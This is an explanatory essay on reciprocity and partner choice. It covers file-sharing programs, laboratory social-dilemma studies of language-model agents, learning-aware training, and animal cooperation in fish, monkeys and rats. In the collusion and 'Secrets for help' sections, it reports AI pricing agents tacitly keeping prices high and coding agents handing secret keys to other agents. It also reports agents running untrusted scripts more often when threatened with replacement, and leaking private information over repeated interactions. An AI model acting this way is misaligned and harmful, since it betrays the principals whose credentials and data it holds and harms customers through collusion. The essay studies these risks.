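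Agents can exchange computing time and data in small amounts, but much of what firms want from them is harder to divide. Half a negotiated contract, for example, may be worth nothing. Repayment can also be slow, since a haulier that needs space on a lorry today may have none to offer in return until next month.

Even BitTorrent's rule could be exploited. In 2006, Thomas Locher and colleagues presented BitThief, a program that downloaded whole files without uploading any data. It took help from one stranger after another by connecting to as many peers as it could and collecting the free trial data each one offered.

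BitTyrant, a BitTorrent program that Michael Piatek and colleagues described in *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007), searched for the lowest upload rate that each partner would still reciprocate. An ordinary program divides its upload capacity equally among its partners. If it sends each of them 25 kilobytes a second, and one would reciprocate for anything above 10, most of what it sends that partner brings nothing extra in return. BitTyrant raised its rate by 20% when a partner sent nothing back, and cut it by 10% after the partner had reciprocated three times in a row. It used the freed capacity to upload to other partners, starting with those that sent the most data relative to the upload rate they required.

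In real downloads over a fairly fast connection for the time, BitTyrant was typically 70% faster than the ordinary program. It followed the rule of reciprocity but gave as little as the rule allowed. Piatek and colleagues also found that if everyone used such programs and held back whatever earned no return, downloads could become slower on average. BitTorrent worked as well as it did partly because most people left the default settings alone and gave more than they had to. A firm that adjusts its agent to increase profits has more reason than someone downloading a film to look for ways to give less.

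## Experiments on reciprocity among language-model agents

Researchers have had language models play social dilemmas in the laboratory to test what an agent does when helping leaves it worse off and its partner may not return the help. Moltbook and BitTorrent leave that question open. In the laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, the chance of another round and sometimes the partner's behaviour.

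### CoopEval

The broadest of these studies is CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of getting agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they counted as two models. They told every agent to maximise its own points. The agents played four games:

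- Prisoner's Dilemma: the payoffs are Ann and Ben's.
- Public goods game: three players each decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. All get 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but one who holds back while the others contribute gets 2.
- Trust game: an investor decides whether to invest while a recipient decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate. If the recipient keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.
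- Traveler's dilemma: two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, and perfect reasoners end up at $2.

The table gives mean payoffs over all models and games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results of a simulation in which better-scoring models displaced the others.

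| Condition | Mean payoff | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Single game** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated game with a fixed partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Changing partners, with each partner's record visible** | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| **Changing partners, with the records of their past partners too** | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

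In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. When agents played repeatedly with a fixed partner, with δ = 0.8 and the past three rounds visible to them, the mean payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59. However, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, whereas tit-for-tat always starts by cooperating.

When partners changed every round, agents could see how their new partner had treated others, which is the information indirect reciprocity requires. Payoffs were much lower than with a fixed partner, and lower still when agents also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation improved when the models saw fewer past rounds. It also improved when δ was lowered, although a lower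 δ should have reduced cooperation.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that players can allow to choose for them, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose a mediator will cooperate for both Ann and Ben if both delegate to it, but will defect for either one who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Ann gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for herself. If Ann delegates and Ben does not, the mediator defects for her, as she would have done herself. Delegating is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better.

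A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 1.5. If Ben cooperates, Ann now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 1.5 by cooperating, all of it from his payment, and 1 by defecting. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation her better choice whatever he does, so she has reason to cooperate even if she doesn't trust him or expect to meet him again.

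The agents in CoopEval wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which to use. One good proposal was often enough to make all of them cooperate. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B frequently failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which largely explains why mediators did less well than contracts. Payments under contracts could also make the agents' payoffs unequal. Gemini without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous.

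In theory, fixed partners, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation, and so can changing partners if agents see enough of one another's history. The gaps in the table therefore reflect how these models played more than what the rules allowed. But mediators and contracts had the advantage that the experimenters' software carried out every plan and collected every payment. Two firms would need a platform, an escrow service or a court to do the same. Reciprocity requires only the two parties, so its 0.59 is more useful than the ranking suggests wherever enforcement is expensive.

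### When better-scoring models spread

The rise from 0.59 to 0.99 came from a change in the mix of models, not from any agent learning to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of the six models and increased the share of those that scored above average, as if users were switching to better agents. They repeated this 1,000 times, using the payoffs from the original games. With fixed partners, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B scored worst against the final populations, which consisted mostly of models that cooperated with one another.

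In single games the same process lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02, because it removed the more cooperative agents. Competition between agents can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on whether defectors face consequences.

This is encouraging for reciprocity, since it answers the worry that users will abandon cooperative agents for greedier ones. But the users in the simulation could choose only from six general-purpose models. None was built to give as little as its partners would tolerate, as the file-sharing program BitTyrant was, and Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such agents.

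The study also ran each combination of models only three times. Its averages over more than 50,000 decisions are informative, but its results for individual pairings are not. The difference between the averages for fixed partners and mediators is also uncertain, because the two are close and their margins of error are 0.14 and 0.08, respectively.

No agent could choose its partner, which is a larger gap for comparing explanations of cooperation. The software assigned partners even when they changed every round, so an agent could refuse to cooperate but could not leave or look for someone better. The study therefore does not show whether reciprocity would survive if a cheat could leave for a new partner, or whether partner choice would have done better than either.

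### Responding to the partner

The models defect in single games and often cooperate in repeated ones, so they clearly respond to repetition. This doesn't show that they reciprocate, because an agent might cooperate whenever it reads that there will be more rounds, whatever its partner does.

CoopEval offers some evidence that agents respond to a partner's past behaviour. With changing partners, agents defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning, and it found appeals to reciprocity only occasionally with fixed partners and never with changing ones. Most of the reasoning concerned the agent's own payoff, which does not count against reciprocity because a selfish agent can have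 good reasons to reciprocate. Cooperation with fixed partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma was about the same at δ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This does not count against reciprocity either, because all three values are above the threshold of one half.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, measured the response to partners more directly. They had five commercial models each play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, in 10,000 games of ten rounds. They then calculated how an agent's chance of cooperating depended on its own last move and on its partner's. An invented example shows how this works:

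| What happened in the last round | Chance that the agent now cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 90% |
| Only the agent cooperated | 70% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 40% |
| Neither cooperated | 10% |

On average, this agent cooperates 65% of the time after its partner has cooperated and 40% after its partner has defected, a difference of 25 points. It cooperates 80% of the time after it has cooperated itself and 25% after it has defected, a difference of 55 points. For tit-for-tat, the partner's last move would make a difference of 100 points and the agent's own last move would make no difference.

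In all five models, the agent's own last move had more effect on whether it cooperated next than its partner's last move did. The gap was modest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and much larger for the rest. A partner's cooperation still made four of the models more likely to cooperate, but made Qwen3-235B less likely to. Few agents played textbook tit-for-tat. About 95% of the move sequences that the researchers labelled as closest to it did not exactly fit tit-for-tat or any of the other three standard strategies they considered.

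The design may understate how much the agents responded to their partners. Han and colleagues told some agents that they were cooperative and others that they were selfish. An agent with a fixed tendency to cooperate or defect will appear to follow its own last move, even if it never considers that move. The agents also knew that the game would end after ten rounds, which gives perfect reasoners no reason to reciprocate.

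In the same experiment, Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by numbers from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes the units but not the incentives. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the multiplier, so any single cooperation rate may be misleading. At every scale, Grok and Qwen cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. A firm therefore cannot assume that its agent will follow a short description of how to treat partners.

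### Generous and extortionate partners

As with the flycatchers, controlling what the partner does is a stronger test. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models against programs that were either generous or extortionate. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four such programs.

Generous and extortionate programs both cooperate with a probability that depends on the last round. A generous program keeps mutual cooperation going and accepts some losses to do so. An extortionate program cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, while taking most of the gain for itself. If Ben were extortionate, Ann would still earn more by helping him than by refusing, but he would earn more than she would.

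Jung and colleagues measured how much more often each model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones.

| Model | Type | Extra cooperation with generous partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | Reasoning | 53 points |
| **DeepSeek-R1 7B** | Reasoning | 33 points |
| **Olmo-3-7B** | Reasoning | 2 points |
| **Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, average** | No extended reasoning | −3 points |

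Llama was also 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance, and it makes an agent easy to exploit. The reasoning models had the opposite weakness. They often compared the payoffs for a single round, chose to defect because that payoff was higher, and ended up in mutual defection.

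Jung and colleagues reduced this kind of impatience in Qwen with a single sentence reminding it that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with the two kinds of partner rose from 53 to 80 points. The blue jays needed a box that held back their food for four rounds to get a similar benefit. The reminder did not help Llama.

Retaliation was less clearly the right response than Jung and colleagues suggest. Their extortionate programs never changed their rules, and a player facing a fixed extortioner earns the most points by giving in. Retaliating helps the player only if the other party notices and behaves better later, which a firm might do but a scripted program never does. The experiment therefore shows that some models can tell good partners from bad ones, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so would earn them more.

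Agents also differed from people when everyone knew which round was the last. In ten-round games, Jung and colleagues found that agents' cooperation often broke down irregularly, sometimes early, whereas people's usually breaks down near the end. The slow learning that preserved most cooperation in Selten and Stoecker's human experiment may therefore not preserve it among agents.

### Reciprocity in groups

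It is harder to retaliate against one party when several share an outcome. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an earlier human experiment with language models in place of people. In a network of more than 600 agents, each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours, making one choice per round that applied to all of them. Because an agent could not help one neighbour while punishing another, the experiment tests whether agents cooperate more when their neighbours do, rather than testing direct reciprocity.

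Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to the human results. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, it cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people, and in both cases cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The similar average is not surprising, because the researchers selected Llama 4 for its resemblance to people. But it responded to neighbours quite differently from people. After an agent had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again, given what its neighbours had done, typically differed from the human figure by about 39 percentage points. A human-like overall level of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that agents reciprocate as people do.

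In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six players that had to avoid a shared disaster. Each player began with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. The target was 120 units, or 20 each if shared equally. If the pot fell short, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. Reaching the target was worthwhile for the group as a whole only if p was above one half.

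Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. At 10% risk, they were paying half their money to avoid an expected loss of a tenth of their money. Three could usually name the more profitable strategy when the researchers asked them separately, but they kept contributing the same amount. When copies of one model play together, this habit looks like cooperation that adapts to the situation.

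When Huynh and colleagues replaced the other five players with scripted ones, the models did react. The table shows the average number of units each model contributed per game.

| Model | Others always gave 0 | Others always gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 30.7 | 32.9 |

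A reciprocator would give more to the generous group. Only Claude clearly did, while Qwen gave most to the group that gave nothing. Keeping everything was the most profitable choice in both columns, because the group that gave nothing could not reach the target and the generous group would reach it without the model's help. GPT's low contributions to generous partners were therefore more consistent with self-interest than with a failure to understand the game. Qwen and Grok kept contributing large amounts after the result was certain, which neither reciprocity nor self-interest explains.

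A group that gave exactly enough was also fragile. Six copies of Gemini reached the target every time, but five copies and one Qwen did so in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round, when the others had no later round in which to retaliate. Even in earlier rounds, a player could punish Qwen only by giving less to the pot, which would have hurt everyone.

Competition between models favoured cooperation in CoopEval, but here it sometimes made groups less likely to reach their target. Within any one group, whoever gives less keeps more, whatever happens to the group. When Huynh and colleagues simulated users copying higher earners in a population of six agents, Qwen spread most. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the models had been picked at random. In a population of 30, where agents from many groups competed, Gemini did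 best at moderate and high risk. The CoopEval result may therefore hold mainly when agents interact in pairs or small groups, where a defector bears more of the consequences.

### Training agents to shape one another

Most of the models in these experiments learned to be cooperative or selfish before they interacted with their partners. Another approach is to train agents together. Ordinary trial-and-error training tends to produce defection, because each agent treats the other's current behaviour as fixed, and defecting earns more against any fixed move in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In learning-aware training, each agent also takes into account how its own actions affect what the other learns.

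Suppose Ann helps with probability a after Ben has helped her, and with probability b after he has not. Helping costs Ben 1 now and raises his chance of getting 2 in the next round by a − b. He therefore gains from helping, and will gradually learn to do it, if

2δ(a − b) > 1.

With δ = 0.8, the gap between a and b must be more than 0.625. If Ann considers only the current round, she will set both to zero, and Ben will learn to defect. If she considers what he is learning, she will keep the gap wide enough to teach him to help.

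Ann does not have to be fair to get Ben's help. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the gap is 0.7 and Ben still learns to help every time, though Ann skips a fifth of her favours. She has learned to extort him, and averages 2.2 per round to his 1.6.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early version of this training in 2018. Their agents calculated how their own behaviour would change the partner's next learning step, which required assumptions about how the partner learned. In 2024, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues replaced this calculation with an estimate based on many rounds of actual play. Their paper, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, also offers an explanation of how cooperation arises. Agents first learn to extort learners that do not consider their partner's learning. When two of these agents meet, each pushes the other to help more, and they can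 end up cooperating.

Later work makes the method more relevant to language models. Dereck Piche and colleagues adapted a learning-aware method to them in *Learning robust social strategies with large language models* (2025), aiming for agents that cooperate without letting greedy partners exploit them. In 2026, Marissa Weis and colleagues trained agents against a varied mix of partners. The agents learned to adapt to a partner during a single game, which made them open to extortion, and mutual extortion again led to cooperation. They did not need separate instructions about how their partners learned.

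This training method is the most direct answer so far to models that ignore their partners, because it rewards an agent for making its help conditional. But it requires a partner that can learn, which is a weakness for deployed agents. An agent that starts every session without memory cannot learn from one deal to the next. The firm behind the agent can learn by reviewing the results and changing the agent's instructions, but it may do so too slowly or rarely for another firm's agent to influence it. Firms also have different aims from researchers, and one that trained its agent for profit might be content for the agent to extort its partners.

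### Collusion

Agents that reciprocate well can also use reciprocity to collude against others. Two firms that sell the same product are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if both earn more when both keep prices high, but each would earn still more by undercutting the other. The threat of retaliation can keep both firms' prices high, so customers pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways in which systems of many agents can fail, alongside conflict and failures of coordination.

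The best-known demonstration uses programs much simpler than language models. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, but they regularly learned to charge more than the competitive price.

High prices could mean that the programs were colluding, or just that they had failed to learn that cutting prices is profitable. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This is the same kind of test as removing a flycatcher's helpful neighbour, and it shows that the programs had learned to retaliate. Like generous tit-for-tat, their temporary punishment avoids endless retaliation.

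Language models can reach high prices with far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached high prices without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The researchers also found evidence that the agents kept prices up partly to avoid price wars.

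Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm those outside the arrangement, which complicates the case for making agents better at reciprocity. Two haulage firms could use agents to share spare lorry space, which also benefits their customers, or to keep their rates high, which does not. Both arrangements depend on the same ability to remember a partner's conduct and retaliate, so regulators would have to look at what the agents cooperate on.

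### Secrets for help

Reciprocity can also harm the agent's own principal. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI coding agents with stalled tasks gave away secret keys when other agents offered to help. Such keys let anyone who has them use an account or service. Agents warned that they would be replaced if they failed also ran untrusted scripts twice as often.

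The agents may have handed over keys because it seemed the quickest way to finish their tasks, rather than to return a favour. An agent can therefore make a bad exchange even if it has no tendency to reciprocate. The problem would be worse for an agent trained to repay help, since an attacker could do it a small favour first and ask for something valuable later.

*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) describes a simulated site modelled on Moltbook, where thousands of agents interacted over a simulated month. Agents violated privacy more when tested over several turns of social interaction than in a single exchange. Longer relationships give agents more opportunity to reciprocate, but also make it easier for others to extract information.

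A firm can reduce this risk by limiting what its agent can give away. An agent that swaps spare computing time with other agents does not need access to passwords, and without that access, a partner cannot persuade it to reveal them.

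## Partner choice among animals

A monkey that gets nothing back for its grooming can groom another monkey instead of retaliating, if others are within reach. Being able to switch partners makes reciprocity harder to sustain when cheats use it to escape retaliation, but it also lets victims leave cheats, which in some conditions is enough to sustain cooperation.

### Biological markets

In Noë and Hammerstein's theory of biological markets, animals compare offers before choosing a partner. The traders belong to two classes, each with something the other wants. For example, some caterpillars produce sugary nectar for ants, and the ants protect them from predators. Noë and Hammerstein also assume that traders cannot take what they want by force or drive their rivals away, so members of the more common class can compete only by offering more.

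Suppose gardeners compete for jobs that each pay 6. Careless work takes effort worth 1, careful work takes effort worth 3, and customers can tell who is careful by looking at the gardens next door. If all the gardeners are careless, each nets 5 from a job but may not get one. A gardener who switched to careful work would always get a job and would net 3 from it. A gardener does better by staying careless as long as the chance of getting a job is above 3/5, which means fewer than five gardeners for every three jobs. With more gardeners than that, careful work is the better choice, and standards rise without punishment.

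Noë and Hammerstein give the general form of this limit. If a deal is worth x to the seller and costs the seller c₁ with low effort or c₂ with high effort, low effort is stable as long as there are no more than about (x − c₁)/(x − c₂) sellers per buyer. This limit applies only when buyers can easily compare offers.

Some animals seem to respond to supply and demand. Male scorpionflies bring females a dead insect as a gift before mating, and Noë and Hammerstein report that females turn down small gifts when many males are offering but accept any gift when few are. How easily animals can compare offers also seems to matter. Caterpillars of butterfly species that lay their eggs in clusters next to ants' nests, where ants can easily compare them, produce much more nectar than caterpillars of species that live alone and farther away.

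Noë and Hammerstein think that partnerships in which cheating hardly matters are more common than those in which it is a serious problem. They add that this may be because cheating has destroyed most of the partnerships that could otherwise exist, and biologists can study only those that survived.

### Leaving after a defection

Partner choice can also work against cheats. The simplest rule is to cooperate, stay with a partner that cooperates, and leave one that defects.

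Suppose half of a large population follows this rule and the other half always defects. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma with Ann and Ben's payoffs. The first pairs are random. After each round, pairs of cooperators stay together and everyone else gets a new partner at random. Moving doesn't reduce a player's payoff.

In the first round, half the cooperators meet another cooperator and get 2, while the other half get 0, so cooperators average 1. Defectors get 3 or 1 and average 2. Half the cooperators are now in lasting pairs. The rest look for new partners alongside all the defectors, who outnumber them two to one.

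| Round | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Cooperators' total so far | Defectors' total so far | Cooperators among those seeking a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 in 2 |
| **2** | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 1 in 3 |
| **3** | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.83 | 5.17 | 1 in 4 |
| **4** | 1.60 | 1.40 | 5.43 | 6.57 | 1 in 5 |
| **7** | 1.75 | 1.25 | 10.56 | 10.44 | 1 in 8 |

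Cooperators earn more per round from the fourth round and lead in total from the seventh. Defectors do worse and worse because they increasingly meet only each other. The biologist Athena Aktipis modelled a rule of this kind in 2004. Bshary and Noë describe the same effect in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, where partners leave individuals that help little, while cooperative pairs stay together.

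A player following the rule only has to notice whether its current partner helped in the last round. It doesn't need to identify other players or remember earlier rounds, so a defector gains nothing by returning under a new name.

As the earlier calculation showed, a defector that moves freely does better than a cooperator in a settled pair only if more than half of its new partners cooperate. Here, no defector meets that condition after the first round. Even if nine in ten players started as cooperators, cooperators would make up only 47% of those seeking partners in round two, because most would already have paired off with each other. In a real population, however, births, deaths and accidental separations keep adding cooperators to those seeking partners, and defectors can exploit them.

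Leaving defectors also works slowly. If only one player in ten cooperates at the start, cooperators first earn more than defectors in the twelfth round, and first lead in total in the 27th. If the game may end after any round, cooperators in the half-and-half population earn more overall only when the chance of another round is above about 0.8. Tit-for-tat players who could not change partners would need a chance of only two thirds in the same population, because each would lose to a defector once, whereas a player who leaves may meet a new defector every round.

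A single mistake also ends a good partnership and sends both cooperators back among the defectors. Separating avoids the long feuds of tit-for-tat, but after the fourth round each has only about a one in six chance of finding another cooperator on the next attempt.

### Reef fish and their cleaners

The cleaner wrasse is a small fish that eats parasites from the skin and gills of other fish, its clients. It stays within a few cubic metres of reef, called a cleaning station, and clients come to it, often 5 to 30 times a day. Both sides gain when the cleaner eats parasites, but it prefers the mucus that protects a client's skin, so it is tempted to cheat by eating that instead.

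Some clients have small territories with only one cleaning station in reach, while others range widely and can choose among several. *The Ubiquitous Influence of Partner Choice* (Bshary and Noë, 2003) reports Red Sea observations in which a client of each kind arrived at the same time. The cleaner served the wide-ranging client first in 65 of 66 cases. That client was the smaller of the two in 21 of them, so cleaners were not simply choosing the larger meal.

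The clients also tended to leave cleaners that ignored them. Bshary and a colleague followed 13 long-nosed parrotfish for up to two hours each. A parrotfish typically returned to the same station for its next inspection 60% of the time if the cleaner had inspected it, but 0% of the time if the cleaner had ignored it in favour of another client.

Wide-ranging clients might still have offered cleaners better food, perhaps because they pick up more parasites. In *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, Bshary and Grutter therefore replaced the clients with two plastic plates that carried equal amounts of prawn. They left one plate in place until the cleaner had fed from it. They removed the other if the cleaner did not feed from it first, to mimic a client leaving for another station.

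The 12 cleaners showed no clear preference at first. By the second session of five trials, ten of them usually began with the plate that would leave. The next day the experimenters swapped the plates' roles, and by the end of that day 11 of the 12 had changed their preference to match. So a client's readiness to leave is enough to get it served sooner. The cleaners need not understand that the client might leave, since learning to start with the food that disappears would produce the same behaviour.

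Clients' ability to choose between cleaners explains how quickly they are served better than it explains how often cleaners cheat by biting their mucus. Bshary and Noë found that cleaners bit predators far less often than harmless clients, whether or not the client had other stations to visit. Predators can eat the cleaner, so they don't need another station to get honest service. Harmless clients with only one station chase a cleaner that bites them, which is partner control, while those with several usually swim off.

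Supply and demand also failed a direct test. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Marine Cleaning Mutualism Defies Standard Logic of Supply and Demand*, removed almost half the cleaners from a reef. The remaining cleaners should have been able to bite their clients more and spend less effort soothing them with fin strokes. They did serve more clients that range widely, but neither biting nor stroking changed. The researchers' models suggest that this is because an extra mouthful is worth less to a cleaner that has already eaten well, which can cancel out the effect of scarcity.

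Bshary and Noë disagree about how to interpret a cleaner's bite. Bshary calls it cheating. Noë regards it as part of bargaining over the terms of cleaning, in which a cleaner tests how much a client will tolerate. When a client swims off, the cleaner loses a meal on either view, but Bshary doubts that the client is bargaining. He thinks it has just had a bad experience and now prefers to go elsewhere.

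### Monkeys with a skill to sell

In *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009) created a market in two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. Grooming is useful for studying such a market because it takes time a monkey could spend feeding, and researchers can measure how much each animal gives and gets.

The science writer Ed Yong describes the set-up in *Monkeynomics* (2009). After seven months of observation, the team gave each group a container with five pieces of apple visible inside. They trained one low-ranking female per group to touch the lid, which they then opened by remote control, so that only she seemed able to feed the group. She had previously groomed others much more than they groomed her, but now the balance reversed.

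The team then added another container and trained a second low-ranking female to open it. The second female began to receive more grooming. The first female's ratio of grooming received to grooming given fell about halfway back to its original level, according to *Vervet monkeys*, Noë's page about the project.

Fruteau and colleagues conclude that the monkeys adjusted their grooming to the females' value as partners. The first female was no less skilled or generous than before, but the group no longer depended on her. However, the monkeys may have followed a simpler rule, grooming each female in proportion to what she provided without comparing the two. Yong reports that the team divided the apple between the two containers, so the first female was also providing less food than before, and this rule would have led to much the same behavior. The experiment also involved only four providers.

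Observations of baboons avoid this difficulty. Female baboons like to handle other females' infants, and must groom the mother before she allows it. Peter Henzi and Louise Barrett predicted that females would have to groom longer when the group had fewer infants, and the females did. Access to one infant is much the same service whether the group has two infants or ten, so the longer grooming is better evidence that scarcity increases the grooming needed for access. But nobody varied the number of infants experimentally, so something else may have changed along with it and caused the longer grooming.

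### Rats freed from a trap

Earlier experiments had shown that rats give more food to partners that have fed them. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024) let rats choose between partners that had treated them differently. Here the favour was release from a trap, and the later task was different.

Each of 19 female rats spent two periods in a transparent tube. In one, a cage-mate could open the door and let her out, and the two then had ten minutes to pull in a tray of oats together. In the other, a lock kept a different cage-mate from opening the door, and that cage-mate pulled in food for itself while the trapped rat could see and smell it. Three hours after the second period, all three rats met in a cage with a tray that took two rats to pull in.

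The rats made 48% more joint pulls with the partner that had freed them than with the other partner, and started sooner. In a separate test, nine rats worked with sisters no more than with unrelated cage-mates, though nine is too few to rule out a moderate preference for kin.

Engelhardt and colleagues interpret the result as direct reciprocity. Partner choice seems a better description, because the rats were choosing whom to work with, and a joint pull fed both at once, so it required no sacrifice to be repaid later.

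The reason for the choice is less clear. The helpful partner had opened the door and then shared ten minutes of successful feeding, so the rat may have preferred it for the food rather than the rescue. But rats that had pulled together more often in the first stage did not pull together more often in the last one, which is evidence against the food explanation. The unhelpful partner had been unable to help, so the experiment doesn't show that rats distinguish inability from refusal, as the flycatchers seemed to. Since both rats had to pull, the result may also partly reflect the rescuer's preference.

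### Choice or control among primates

Primates provide most of the evidence on whether animals rely more on choosing partners or on controlling the ones they have. Schino and Aureli argue in *Reciprocity in group-living animals* that partner choice matters more.

Three reviews covering dozens of primate species all found that individuals give most help to those that give them most. Partner control could produce this pattern if each favour prompted one in return. Partner choice could also produce it if each animal compared what its companions had given it over months and favoured the most generous. Only partner control predicts that an animal will be more helpful just after receiving help.

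Several studies looked for both short-term and long-term reciprocity in the same animals. Japanese macaques showed no short-term link between grooming received and grooming given, yet over longer periods they gave most grooming to those that groomed them most. In other studies, monkeys returned grooming straight away, but only for 7 to 35% of bouts. When the researchers removed those bouts from the data, the long-term match between giving and receiving remained.

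The presence of alternatives also seems to matter, as the experiments with capuchin monkeys suggested. The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon make manioc beer and share it. Their households returned beer to one another over the long term, but only socially distant households repaid each other in the short term.

Schino and Aureli argue partly by elimination, attributing the pattern to partner choice if quick repayment doesn't explain it. They reason that a favour's effect must fade with time, so little should remain after the period in which they can detect it. But rats returned favours four days later, and a monkey could slowly adjust its grooming to one companion's long record without comparing that companion with anyone else. This would be partner control, but it would produce the same data as partner choice.

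Animals could also help each other reciprocally without paying any attention to the help they receive. *Symmetry-based reciprocity* (Campennì and Schino, 2016) simulated 50 agents with no memory, each of which helped whichever available agent was nearest or most like itself. If A is near B, then B is near A, so help tended to go both ways. But when agents reproduced according to their success and some never helped, the selfish agents always won, even when the recipient gained 50 times what the helper lost. In an earlier model by the same researchers, agents that favoured whoever had helped them most held out against selfish ones. Nearness may therefore explain who helps whom at a given time, but help that sets the helper back is unlikely to last unless something directs it away from those who never give any.

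Schino and Aureli, like Carter and Wilkinson, count partner choice as a form of reciprocity, so they take this evidence to show that reciprocity is common among group-living animals. Many sceptics define reciprocity more narrowly, and by their definition the same evidence supports partner choice as a rival explanation.

The two processes would still lead to different behaviour when a third party appears. Suppose Ann and Ben water each other's plants equally often, and then a more helpful neighbour moves in. Ann will keep helping Ben as before if she responds only to what he does, but she will help him less if she compares the two neighbours, even though he has done nothing differently. The vervet experiment would have tested this if the first female's container had stayed full when the second one arrived.

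Nearly all of this evidence comes from primates that live in groups, where other partners are always nearby and already familiar. Schino and Aureli expect partner control to matter more among animals that don't form lasting relationships, unless they can easily sample several partners before committing.

### When choice fails

Partner choice does not protect an animal with nowhere else to go. Fish with only one cleaning station within reach have to wait while the cleaner serves others. Leaving must also be physically possible. Bshary and Noë's later review describes a slow-swimming pufferfish that flinched at almost every touch of an adult cleaner's mouth, a sign that the cleaner was eating mucus rather than parasites. The pufferfish avoids adult cleaners but cannot get away quickly if one reaches it.

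An animal must also be able to judge what it is getting. A female scorpionfly can assess the dead insect a male offers before she mates, and a client fish feels at once when a cleaner bites it. If an animal discovers poor service only much later, it has no reason to leave in time, and honest partners look no better than cheats.

Partner choice doesn't necessarily favour the fairest partner. Male purple martins let a second pair nest in a spare hole they control, then father some of that pair's young. Noë and Hammerstein report that these males prefer yearlings, whose immature plumage marks them as weak rivals. The yearlings gain a nest they would otherwise lack, but the older males choose them partly because the yearlings can't demand more.

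In general, the side with more alternatives can get the other to give more. Hammerstein notes that when dominant animals choose among subordinates, they can extract more cooperation than they otherwise could. Science News' *Will groom for snuggles* reports that low-ranking vervets and mangabeys had to groom mothers longer than high-ranking ones did for access to an infant. But the biologist Sandra Vehrencamp argued in 1983 that subordinates' ability to join another group limits how much dominant animals can exploit them.

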